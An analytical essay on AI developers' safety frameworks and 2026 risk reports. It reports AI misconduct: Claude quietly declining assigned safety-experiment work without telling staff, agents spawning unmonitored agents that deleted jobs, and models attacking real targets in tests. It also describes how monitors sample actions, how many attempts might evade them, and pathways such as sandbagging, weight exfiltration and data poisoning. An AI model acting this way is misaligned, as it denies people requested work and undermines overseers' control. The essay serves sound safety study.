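OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels. According to OpenAI's announcement, a High capability "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm", while a Critical one "could introduce unprecedented new pathways". These descriptions refer to possible outcomes, but the specific thresholds describe abilities, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't specify what probability of such harm it would accept.

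Google DeepMind comes closest to making a claim about probability when it associates its critical capability levels with a "heightened risk of severe harm". But Lily Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that the company doesn't define these terms, so outsiders can't check whether a model poses that much risk. DeepMind calls its levels for misaligned models exploratory and uses them only to prompt further work, without attaching any criteria for acceptable risk.

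In 2025, before Anthropic's latest rewrite of its framework, Stelling and colleagues assessed the frameworks of 12 companies. They found that only Meta and xAI had published concrete pathways to harm, and that neither gave probabilities for them. xAI, for example, listed five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon but did not state how likely an attacker is to complete them.

Ten of the 12 companies also had little or nothing in their frameworks about monitoring changes outside the company, such as more capable attackers. If the number of attempted attacks rose from 10 to 1,000 a year, a threshold based only on the model's capability would stay the same, even though the risk had grown a hundredfold.

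Cohere excluded several risks from its framework, including models that replicate themselves, partly because research on how likely these risks are was immature. This is a weak reason, because immature research doesn't show that the probability is low. Cohere would have made a better case by arguing that its own models were far from being able to replicate themselves.

### "Cannot rule out" as a trigger

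Companies sometimes apply protections before they know whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, because it is hard to rule out a capability through testing. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against its use for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not determined that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, but it could not clearly rule this out, as it had been able to do for earlier models.

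Two months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated it as having High capability in biology and chemistry, though the company said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Both companies were uncertain about their models' abilities and thought that releasing a dangerous model without protections would be much worse than adding protections it didn't need. Neither was claiming that an attack had become likely. Their decisions were reasonable, since most customers could still use the models.

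This trigger depends on the quality of the tests as well as on the model. A developer that runs bad tests may rule out an ability that its model has. Once the best models pass every available test, "we cannot rule it out" will be true of each new model and will no longer help identify which ones need the most protection.

Anthropic was close to this position in February 2026. Its policy at the time had a threshold for models able to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It had therefore committed to publishing a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.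 Taking the precaution in either case is a good solution when a threshold is hard to judge and the precaution imposes little burden.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The company isolated its test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and monitored it for risky actions. It also paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements.

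By September 1, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI had run more tests and believed that Astra did meet the threshold, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). If it had waited for this conclusion before acting, it would have used weaker controls for more than three weeks while developing a model with Critical hacking ability.

One such case doesn't show how often models turn out to have a capability that their developers couldn't rule out. Developers could make this easier to learn by giving a probability, such as "We think there is a 30 percent chance that this model meets the threshold." Outsiders could then check whether about three in ten of the models given that estimate met the threshold.

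### The 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic published the first scaling policy in September 2023. It kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards in its first major update, *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024). Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, Anthropic will keep its existing protections against known weapons on its own, but stronger security that might stop a hostile government from stealing a model's weights is now only a recommendation to the industry. The company no longer commits to following such recommendations unless its competitors do the same or it has a clear lead.

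Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If it paused while less careful developers went ahead, those developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The company says this situation has not yet arisen but "looks likely enough that we want to prepare for it". It gives no probability, so readers can't tell whether "likely enough" means 10 percent or 60 percent.

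Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, report another reason. Under the old policy, a model that crossed a high threshold would have triggered very costly protections or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on capability claims, because a company's statement that its model has not crossed a threshold is weaker evidence if saying otherwise would cost it billions of dollars. But Anthropic could also have dealt with the problem by letting outsiders decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. It writes that third parties should ideally judge developers' safety arguments, but doubts that suitable organisations exist yet.

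Williams and Freund think the rewrite makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with an unacceptable level of risk, because it drops the commitment to pause. They argue that a pause would also have shown the world that the company took the danger seriously, and that a report of high risk won't get the same reaction if the company carries on. They add that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also object that Anthropic still largely judges its own progress, although the new policy requires regular risk reports.

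They are fairly positive overall, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. The old policy had an escape clause that let the company lower its protections if a competitor was about to reach the same capability without equivalent safeguards. They would rather have an honest policy than a commitment the company won't keep. This is convincing if Anthropic would have used the escape clause. But a commitment can change a company's behaviour even if the company doesn't always keep it, because breaking it publicly is embarrassing.

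In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. The July version adds that the company would "strongly consider" a pause to make its models safer even when the policy doesn't require one. Unlike an if-then rule, this statement doesn't let outsiders predict what the company will do.

### When a possibility is enough to act

How likely a harm must be to justify a precaution depends on what the precaution costs and how much harm it prevents. Suppose a measure costs C and would prevent a loss L that has probability p. The average benefit is p × L, so the measure pays if

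p > C ÷ L.

A $10 million measure that would prevent a $100 billion loss is worth its cost if the loss has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening. If the measure would work only half the time, the chance has to be above 1 in 5,000.

"We cannot rule it out" can be part of an argument that a probability is above 1 in 10,000, but it doesn't establish this by itself. If a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its model has a dangerous ability, the $10 million measure is worth its cost as long as the chance of the loss, given that the model has the ability, is above 1 in 1,000. The developer doesn't need a precise estimate of this second probability. If it is confident that the probability is between 1 in 500 and 1 in 10, it should act, even though the top of that range is 50 times the bottom.

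Uncertainty can also favour a precaution that seems unnecessary on the most likely assumptions. Suppose a precaution is worth taking only if the probability of a loss is at least 1 in 10,000. A forecaster is 90 percent sure that the probability is 1 in a million, but thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it is 1 in 500. The average is about 1 in 5,000, so the precaution is worth taking, even though the most likely probability is a hundred times too low to justify it.

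The cost must include everything people give up. If a $10 million filter also blocks medical research worth $1 billion, the break-even probability rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100. Anthropic lowered this kind of cost when it loosened Claude Fable 5's biology filters.

A company and the public can agree on the probability of a loss and still disagree about whether to act. If the company expects to pay for only 1 percent of a $100 billion loss, the $10 million measure is worth its price to the company only if the probability is above 1 in 100. It is worth its price to society if the probability is above 1 in 10,000. If the probability is between these two figures, a company that considered only its own finances would not act unless a law required it. This is a reason not to leave the choice of thresholds entirely to developers.

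Weighing a precaution's cost against the expected loss it prevents becomes hard when the possible loss is enormous. If a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, spending $10 million to prevent it is worthwhile whenever its probability exceeds 1 in 10 million. But nobody can reliably tell whether an unprecedented event has a probability of 1 in a million or 1 in a billion, so people can justify or reject almost any precaution by choosing a convenient number.

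### Mere possibilities on both sides

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson studied this problem in debates about nanotechnology, where people on both sides relied on what he called mere possibility arguments. Someone making such an argument draws a conclusion from the mere possibility that an action will have some consequence. For example, a person might say "This model could help someone start an epidemic, so nobody should release it" without any evidence about how likely that is.

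Hansson did not dismiss all such arguments, because there may be little else to go on when a technology is new. He worried that people can support almost any conclusion by choosing which possibilities to mention. He proposed listing the possibilities on every side and using scientific knowledge to remove those that don't stand up. The next step is to look for an equally good argument that the same action would have the opposite effect, or that the alternative would have the same bad effect. If there is one, the original argument loses its force. Hansson gave more weight to the remaining possibilities if, for example, their effects would have no clear limit in space or time.

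A model that could help someone start an epidemic could also help a scientist develop a vaccine that stops one. A pause in AI development could prevent a disaster, but Anthropic argues that it could also put a less careful company in the lead. If the mere possibility of catastrophe were enough reason to forbid something, it would forbid both releasing the model and withholding it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein similarly objects that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, because every option carries some risk.

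One reply is that opposite possibilities cancel out only if they are equally likely and equally important. For example, a filter that blocks detailed questions about dangerous viruses could stop a terrorist, but it could also stop a scientist from developing a vaccine. The scientist can apply for special access, ask colleagues or use other tools, while an untrained terrorist has fewer alternatives, so the filter is more likely to stop the terrorist. The filter may still not be worthwhile, because there are far more scientists than terrorists, but people can try to estimate how often it would stop each group.

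The objection about paralysis works against a rule that treats every possible catastrophe as decisive. It doesn't affect the comparison of costs and expected losses, because that comparison can always favour one option over another, however risky both are. Hansson's checks are most useful before this comparison, when people are deciding which possibilities are worth estimating.

People can also choose precautions they can reverse as they learn more. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra were of this kind. A company can turn off a filter in a day, but it may never regain a lead it lost during a long pause. Someone who recommends a pause because it is reversible should therefore consider how likely the company is to fall behind and how bad that would be.

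### The legal standards

California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, sets a standard of risk between bare possibility and likelihood. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Qualifying incidents include a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction and a model escaping its developer's control.

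"Foreseeable" seems to mean more than "impossible to rule out", and "material" presumably excludes trivial risks, but the law sets no minimum probability. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a million deaths. A developer could argue that this chance is too small to be material. A critic could reply that the expected toll is 100 deaths a year, which most people would consider material in any other industry.

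The law also requires large developers to publish how they set thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. These thresholds concern what could happen, whereas the law defines risk by what is foreseeable and material. OpenAI has adopted the same standard of "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm" in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but that it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

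The European Union's AI Act refers to probability more directly, defining risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Developers of the most advanced models can show that they comply with the Act by signing a Code of Practice. Under the Code, they estimate the probability and severity of harm for each major risk, in numbers or in words. They must also define tiers of risk by what their models can do, and may include risk estimates in the definitions.

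The European approach is closer to what Koessler and colleagues propose, since developers must consider probability but can still use capabilities as the trigger. Its weakness is that a developer may describe a probability as "low" without committing to a range, which would make it difficult for a regulator to show later that the estimate was wrong.

### A training delay without an incident

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He called this very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a statement quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). *Anthropic announces six-week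 delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he might extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

No incident prompted Anthropic's decision to delay training. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei said the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. A precaution can be worthwhile even if a disaster is unlikely and none has happened yet, so it doesn't follow from the delay that Anthropic had discovered a serious danger, or from the lack of an incident that the delay was pointless.

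OpenAI slowed down in August because one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and there was early evidence that Astra might have Critical hacking ability. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its security and monitoring, and that its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.

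To judge whether a delay is worthwhile, one has to estimate how much it reduces the probability of harm. Suppose that a six-week delay costs $5 billion and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.05 percentage points. It could therefore be justified when the total risk is only 1 percent, if the work done in those six weeks removed a tenth of that risk, but it would not be justified even at a total risk of 20 percent if the work made no difference.

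In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the right choices can make the risks of building AI very small, and rejects the idea that building it is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. But Amodei considers a complete stop "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. This is another case where either choice could cause harm, so the decision depends on how likely each harm is.

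Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls the essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, Lifland wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international agreement. Much of this disagreement is about facts, such as how quickly safety research reduces the risk and whether China would agree to slow down. Both sides think action is justified before a disaster happens.

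Anthropic's delay also did not follow from a published threshold. The company decided that it needed a higher standard of safety than it had, and nobody outside could have predicted when it would decide this. After earlier slowdowns, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just "ad hoc decisions to slow down". An if-then rule can provide this as long as outsiders can check whether a model has met the condition.

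Companies and legislators may soon write new rules of this kind. OpenAI is rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Amodei wants a law that would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve accordingly. Such a law would make slowdowns more predictable. It would also answer Anthropic's main objection to pausing alone, because it would bind less careful competitors too. But legislators would still need at least a rough estimate of the risk at each level of capability to set the thresholds.

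## Safety cases and company risk reports

Once a model crosses a capability threshold, its developer has to argue that people can still use it safely. The argument may start from what the model can't do, but it increasingly has to cover what the model tends to do and how well the safeguards work.

### Four kinds of safety argument

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four kinds of argument. Suppose a hospital wants an AI agent to run its computer network, and the main fear is that the agent will shut down the equipment in intensive care. The developer could make:

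- An inability argument: the agent couldn't shut down the equipment in any realistic setting, because it fails even simple tests of the skills it would need.
- A control argument: the agent might be able to do so if nobody restricted it, but the hospital's safeguards would stop it.
- A trustworthiness argument: the agent could do so despite the safeguards, but it won't, because it reliably behaves as its developer intended.
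- A deference argument: AI advisers that people have good reason to trust judge the agent to be safe.

Only the inability argument draws a conclusion about outcomes from capability alone. If the agent can't shut down the equipment under any conditions that will arise, the chance that it does so is zero, however badly it behaves and however careless the hospital is. The other arguments also need premises about safeguards, propensity or the reliability of the advisers.

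Google DeepMind published an inability argument in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025). The paper argues that a model that fails its tests is almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming. Five of the tests measure whether a model can get around oversight, and eleven measure whether it can reason about its own situation. None of the models tested showed a concerning level of either ability. The argument doesn't require an estimate of how often a model would try to scheme, but it no longer applies once a model passes the tests.

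Inability arguments get weaker as models improve, even before anyone shows that a model has the dangerous ability. If a developer's confidence that its model can't do X falls from 99 to 80 percent, the upper limit on the chance that the model causes harm by doing X rises from 1 to 20 percent, which is too high to be reassuring when the harm is a catastrophe. Confidence can fall just because the tests have become too easy. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* quotes Anthropic as saying it is less confident than before in one of its assessments because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements.

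### The pilot report of October 2025

Anthropic's risk reports are the fullest public attempt to replace the inability argument. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions by the company's models contributing substantially to a later catastrophe. They called it a risk report rather than a safety case because they weren't arguing that the risk was below a level set in advance.

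In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) reports that the analysis took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people. Bowman found that without monitoring, models could already "do a lot of quite scary things". The usual plan had been to base safety on capability, alignment and control, which roughly match the inability, trustworthiness and control arguments. Bowman considered this plan inadequate for today's models.

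Anthropic (2025) instead went through a set of pathways to catastrophe and stated, for each one, how much reassurance came from the model's abilities, its values, the company's chances of detecting dangerous behaviour, and anything specific to the pathway. The evidence was much more reassuring about long plots than about single harmful acts. A model with a 95 percent chance of getting through each step undetected would complete a one-step plot 95 percent of the time, but a 50-step plot only about 8 percent of the time.

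METR (2025) reviewed the pilot and agreed that the risk was low. Its main disagreement was that Claude Opus 4 could in theory be doing a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the tests would not make obvious. METR thought this unlikely, partly because the model's capabilities were limited, so the same judgment can't be assumed to hold for a more capable model.

### The reports of February and April 2026

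In February 2026, Anthropic applied a similar approach to Claude Opus 4.6, first in its *Sabotage Risk Report* and then in a broader Risk Report. The sabotage section of the broader report makes four main claims: experience with earlier models gave little reason to expect dangerous goals, an alignment assessment found none, the model was unable to undermine that assessment, and the model had limited ability to reason without writing its reasoning down or to carry out long tasks.

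The last two are inability claims, but the third is about whether the model could spoil the evidence about its goals rather than whether it could cause a catastrophe. A model might be able to do great damage but unable to hide a wish to do it.

Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage as "very low but not negligible". The company was mainly concerned with sabotage that would greatly increase the chance of a later catastrophe, for example by half, so the rating is not the chance of catastrophe itself. If that chance is 10 percent, such sabotage would raise it to 15 percent. A 1 percent chance of such sabotage would add only 0.05 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe.

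METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. A reader who accepts this finding should treat "very low" as Anthropic's opinion, though the finding does not mean that the risk was high.

The April update on Claude Mythos Preview has a simpler structure:

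P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success given an attempt).

Anthropic judged the first factor from evidence about alignment and the second from evidence about monitoring and security. It gave no numbers, but if the factors were 2 percent and 5 percent, the chance of harm would be 0.1 percent. This argument is clearer than the February one because it separates evidence that the model won't try from evidence that it would fail if it tried.

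Anthropic described its sources of evidence as "often independent", but it used tests of the model's ability to act covertly to estimate both the chance that the model had hidden harmful goals and the chance that it could act on them without being caught. If those tests missed an ability, the company would have underestimated both.

Mythos Preview had the opportunity to carry out most of the harmful actions Anthropic considered, so the company could no longer rely on limited access alone to rule out any of the pathways. Anthropic also gave less weight to its good experience with earlier models because the jump in ability from Opus 4.6 was unusually large. It disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, which it thought posed no significant risk at this level of capability but would be unacceptable for stronger models.

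### The argument of August 2026

The August Risk Report has the most detailed version of the argument. It covers Anthropic's models as of July 15, mainly Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable internal model called Model 2. Apart from honest mistakes, Anthropic counts a computation inside a model as misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has set for the model.

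Anthropic considers eight pathways to catastrophe. A model could:

- put less than full effort into safety research
- actively undermine particular safety projects
- plant weaknesses in code for future models to use
- poison the training data of future models
- copy its own weights to outside computers and run there
- keep running inside the company without authorisation
- undermine research at other AI developers
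- undermine decisions in major governments.

The company then sorts misalignment into what it already knows about and what it doesn't. Unknown misalignment is either pervasive, meaning that it shows up across a broad range of inputs, or context-dependent, meaning that it appears only in situations narrow enough for tests to miss. For each kind,

expected harm = probability of occurrence × expected harm if it occurs × fraction of the harm left unmitigated.

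Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that a model has some hidden flaw. The flaw would cause $100 billion of damage on average, and monitoring would prevent 90 percent of that. The expected harm is then 0.02 × $100 billion × 0.1, or $200 million. Anthropic's own ratings are in words:

| Kind of misalignment | Probability of occurrence | Expected harm if it occurs | Fraction unmitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
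| Known | High, because Anthropic has observed it | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | Not rated | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low when combined with the next factor (Claim 4) | Included in Claim 4 | Low (Claim 5) |

Three further claims support the whole argument. Claim 1 is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around the oversight Anthropic relies on. Claim 7 is that Anthropic has considered enough threats, and Claim 8 is that probably nobody has made a model misaligned on purpose.

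For Claim 3, Anthropic combines four weaker findings to conclude that severe pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment each suggest that it is "unlikely". Experiments in which researchers deliberately trained misaligned models suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely" to arise by accident, and so does a review of the actual training. The combined conclusion is reasonable if the four kinds of evidence would fail for different reasons, but much less so if one hidden ability could undermine several of them.

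Claim 5 assumes that a model would probably need many attempts to cause most kinds of catastrophe. It also assumes that many of these attempts would happen where Anthropic monitors its models, and that the company would notice at least one and then stop the rest.

How many harmful attempts a model is likely to make before monitoring catches one depends heavily on where it makes them. Anthropic's more thorough monitor checks a random 25 percent of potentially impactful actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2 percent of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use, according to the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). If the monitor recognised every harmful action it checked, it would have a 96 percent chance of catching at least one of 11 attempts at the higher rate, while at the lower rate a 95 percent chance would require about 1,500 attempts. Anthropic's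 other monitors improve these odds, but a later filtering stage, which reduces false alarms about 185-fold, discarded most of the genuine cases in two of the company's tests.

### How much depends on covert capabilities

Nearly all the other claims depend on Claim 1. Anthropic's belief that the known misalignment is fairly harmless (Claim 2) assumes the worst misalignment isn't hidden. Its confidence in earlier models and in the alignment assessment (Claims 3 and 4) assumes signs of severe misalignment would have been visible. Its hope of catching at least one attempt (Claims 5 and 6) assumes the model can't reliably evade the monitors. Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if models had strong covert capabilities.

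So Anthropic again relies on an inability argument, but a narrower one. It now argues that its models are unable to hide signs that they might cause serious harm, and no longer that they are unable to cause it.

This makes it risky to estimate the factors separately. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a model has strong covert capabilities. Without them, there is a 1 percent chance that it has severe hidden misalignment, and 5 percent of the harm would go unmitigated. With them, the figures are 20 and 60 percent. The expected fraction of the potential harm that actually happens is then

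0.95 × 0.01 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.0065, or 0.65 percent.

Averaging each factor and then multiplying the averages would give only 0.15 percent. More than 90 percent of the risk in this example comes from the small chance that Claim 1 is false.

The evidence for Claim 1 comes largely from tests in which models struggle to do complex reasoning without writing it down, to keep incriminating thoughts out of their written reasoning, and to disguise their actions. These are proxy tasks of the kind discussed earlier, and a model with strong covert capabilities might be able to fail them on purpose. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its argument the possibility that models have stronger covert capabilities and more awareness of tests than it believes.

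A training error has also made written reasoning less trustworthy. Anthropic found that some of its models' reasoning had been visible to the systems that scored their answers, so training could have taught the models to write reasoning that earned a good score. The error affected an estimated 5.1 percent of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7 percent for Mythos 5. Anthropic believes it substantially damaged the company's ability to monitor Mythos Preview by reading the model's reasoning. Anthropic had previously thought it had removed almost all such leaks, but then found more.

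### Why the rating rose

Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" after models attacked real targets during cybersecurity tests. According to The Next Web, the company thought its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", but the incidents had made it less certain. Senior people at the company argued on both sides.

It can make sense to raise a rating while standing by the argument for the lower one. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 0.1 percent if the argument is sound and 3 percent if it has a serious flaw. If Anthropic thinks there is a 2 percent chance of such a flaw, the overall estimate is about 0.16 percent. If surprising incidents raise the chance of a flaw to 10 percent, the overall estimate rises to 0.39 percent, although no step in the argument has changed.

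The two ratings also cover slightly different dangers. In February, Anthropic included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, but the August section excludes them. The rating rose even though the definition of the risk had narrowed in this respect.

### Testing the argument

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that much of the structure is an "accounting identity". Every form of misalignment is either known or unknown, and pervasive or not. Expected harm always equals the probability of an event times the harm expected if it occurs times the fraction of that harm left unmitigated, if the terms are defined that way. None of this is evidence that the risk is low, and thezvi doubts that anyone can measure the factors.

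The objection is correct, but an identity can still be useful because it lets a critic accept Claim 2, reject Claim 6 and work out how much the disagreement matters. The bigger problem is that the inputs are imprecise. If "low" could mean anything from 1 to 10 percent, the product of two "low" factors could be anywhere from 0.01 to 1 percent, a hundredfold range. Some inputs haven't been measured even roughly. In April, Anthropic wrote that it hadn't quantified how well it detects training tasks that reward bad behaviour, though it knew the process had caught many problems and missed some.

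Claim 6 seems especially weak. If a model is severely misaligned across a wide range of situations and Anthropic doesn't know it, the company's tests and monitors have failed badly. As thezvi argues, it would then be strange to expect the company to prevent most of the harm. Anthropic considers prevention only "somewhat likely", so the case against pervasive misalignment depends mostly on Claim 3.

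Another objection is that the eight pathways may not be the only ones. According to thezvi, a list of dangers that a developer has already prepared for is a poor sample of the dangers it will face. The list would be better evidence if the developer had built its defences without seeing it, just as an exam is a better test of students who haven't seen the questions. In April, Anthropic claimed only that its pathways were "sufficiently representative" of the risks, not that they were exhaustive. But this weaker claim still relies on the assumption that whatever stops the listed dangers would also stop the unlisted ones.

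The incidents that raised the rating give this objection some support. Offensive hacking isn't one of the main threat models in Anthropic's policy, but hacking tests led to the biggest change in the company's assessment of misalignment.

The hardest objection to answer is that unnoticed failures leave the same record as safety. Anthropic's tests accidentally gave models open access to the internet in 141,006 runs, and the company found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. This is direct evidence against the assumption that Anthropic would soon notice misbehaviour, although the access resulted from a fault in its test environment and not from a model trying to hide its behaviour.

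In a smaller case, an employee whose AI use wasn't logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents without permission checks or monitoring, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic discovered the agents because of the damage, so perhaps nobody would have known if that agent had copied a file instead. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

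Anthropic also disclosed that Claude had quietly declined to invent new ways of making models misaligned during a safety experiment, while agreeing to improve existing ones. Staff noticed three days later, when they read Claude's notes. The refusal may have been well meant, and thezvi doubts that Anthropic should want Claude to do such work readily. But the refusal is still a mild version of the first pathway, and the delay shows that a model can hold back on safety research for days without anyone noticing.

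Despite these objections, thezvi agrees that near-term catastrophe is unlikely and welcomes Anthropic's openness, but leans towards a rating of "medium". That seems a fair response to the uncertainty, although "medium" is no better defined than "low".

### Who checks the argument

Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to review the draft and gave it access to internal messages, documents and code. The model's review, produced in 24 minutes, described the section as candid and largely faithful. It also criticised one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that Anthropic had removed an informative incident from the public version. Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair and published them, but did not expand those parts, citing a lack of time.

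Anthropic didn't rely on the model's approval to reach its conclusion, although this resembles a deference argument. Relying on that approval would have been a mistake, because the model was reviewing an argument about whether models like itself are trustworthy. Its criticisms are more useful than its approval, since people can check them against the record.

Human outsiders had less information. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could test the reasoning but not the facts behind it. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. Earlier in the year, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring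 system and found several new weaknesses. Testing a system this way can show that a premise is false, when a review of the text could show only that it is unsupported.

An outside body can also apply one method to several companies, which makes them easier to compare than if each chose its own threats and its own meaning of "low" risk. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and focuses on the risk that agents could set up and run copies of themselves without permission.

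### A safeguard that was switched off

The eleven-month lapse in Anthropic's biological filters shows how a control argument can fail even if the safeguard works perfectly whenever it is on. In February, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", based partly on outside testers' attempts to get past the filters. Such tests only measure how well the filters work where they are running. For months, the filters had not been running on the platforms that contractors used, which Anthropic hadn't considered a source of risk.

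A gap in coverage can matter more than a flaw in the filter. Suppose a filter stops 99 percent of the dangerous requests that reach it, but 5 percent of dangerous requests never reach it. The share that gets through is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05, or about 6 percent, instead of the 1 percent it would be with full coverage. If attackers learn about the gap and use it, the share could approach 100 percent. Anthropic acknowledged that someone who wanted a weapon could probably have got a job with one of the companies that supplied the contractors.

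Because logging was also off, the lapse looked like an absence of misuse. When Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the conversations, it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from people whose job was to test the models with harmful requests. A working filter would presumably have recorded alarms for many of these harmless conversations, so the empty record should have been a warning. Developers could detect such failures much sooner by regularly sending known bad requests through every platform and checking that each one triggers an alarm.

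Anthropic's staff found no clearly concerning misuse when they read the remaining 62 conversations and a random sample of 30 from the professional testers. The small sample of testers' conversations is the weakest part of the search, because a testing job could have given an attacker access. If the 30 came from the 378 flagged conversations and none was concerning, up to about 35 of the 378 could still have been concerning, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

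Anthropic may well be right that the lapse did little harm, since most of the conversations were short and would-be biological attackers are extremely rare. If so, the lack of attackers kept people safe, not the filters the February rating relied on.

Another incident shows that a company can be quick to fix a problem but slow to detect it. Contractors used a stolen access key to reach several models, including Mythos Preview, without biological filters. Anthropic closed off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip, but the route had been open for weeks, and a fast response can't limit damage done before anyone notices the problem.

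### What "very low" commits a company to

Anthropic says its Risk Reports "quantify risk", but most of its overall ratings are words without defined ranges. "Not negligible" rules out a probability of zero, and "very low" rules out one that most people would call substantial. A yearly chance of 1 in 100 could fit both terms, and so could 1 in 100,000. Only a catastrophe could be evidence against such a rating, and even that wouldn't prove it wrong, since unlikely things sometimes happen.

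Undefined ratings also make mistakes hard to spot. The summary of Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 described the alignment risk as "low" while the body described it as "very low", and Anthropic corrected the summary in June. A reader could see that the words differed but not which one fitted the evidence. The error would have been much easier to notice if the summary had put the risk at 1 percent and the body at 0.01 percent.

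A company that uses these words does commit itself to some comparisons. If "low" means more than "very low", Anthropic has accepted that the risk is higher than it thought in February. thezvi also points out that Claim 8 rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment alone as "low". The total risk from misalignment can't be smaller than that part of it, so it can't be "very low" unless "low" has a different meaning in Claim 8.

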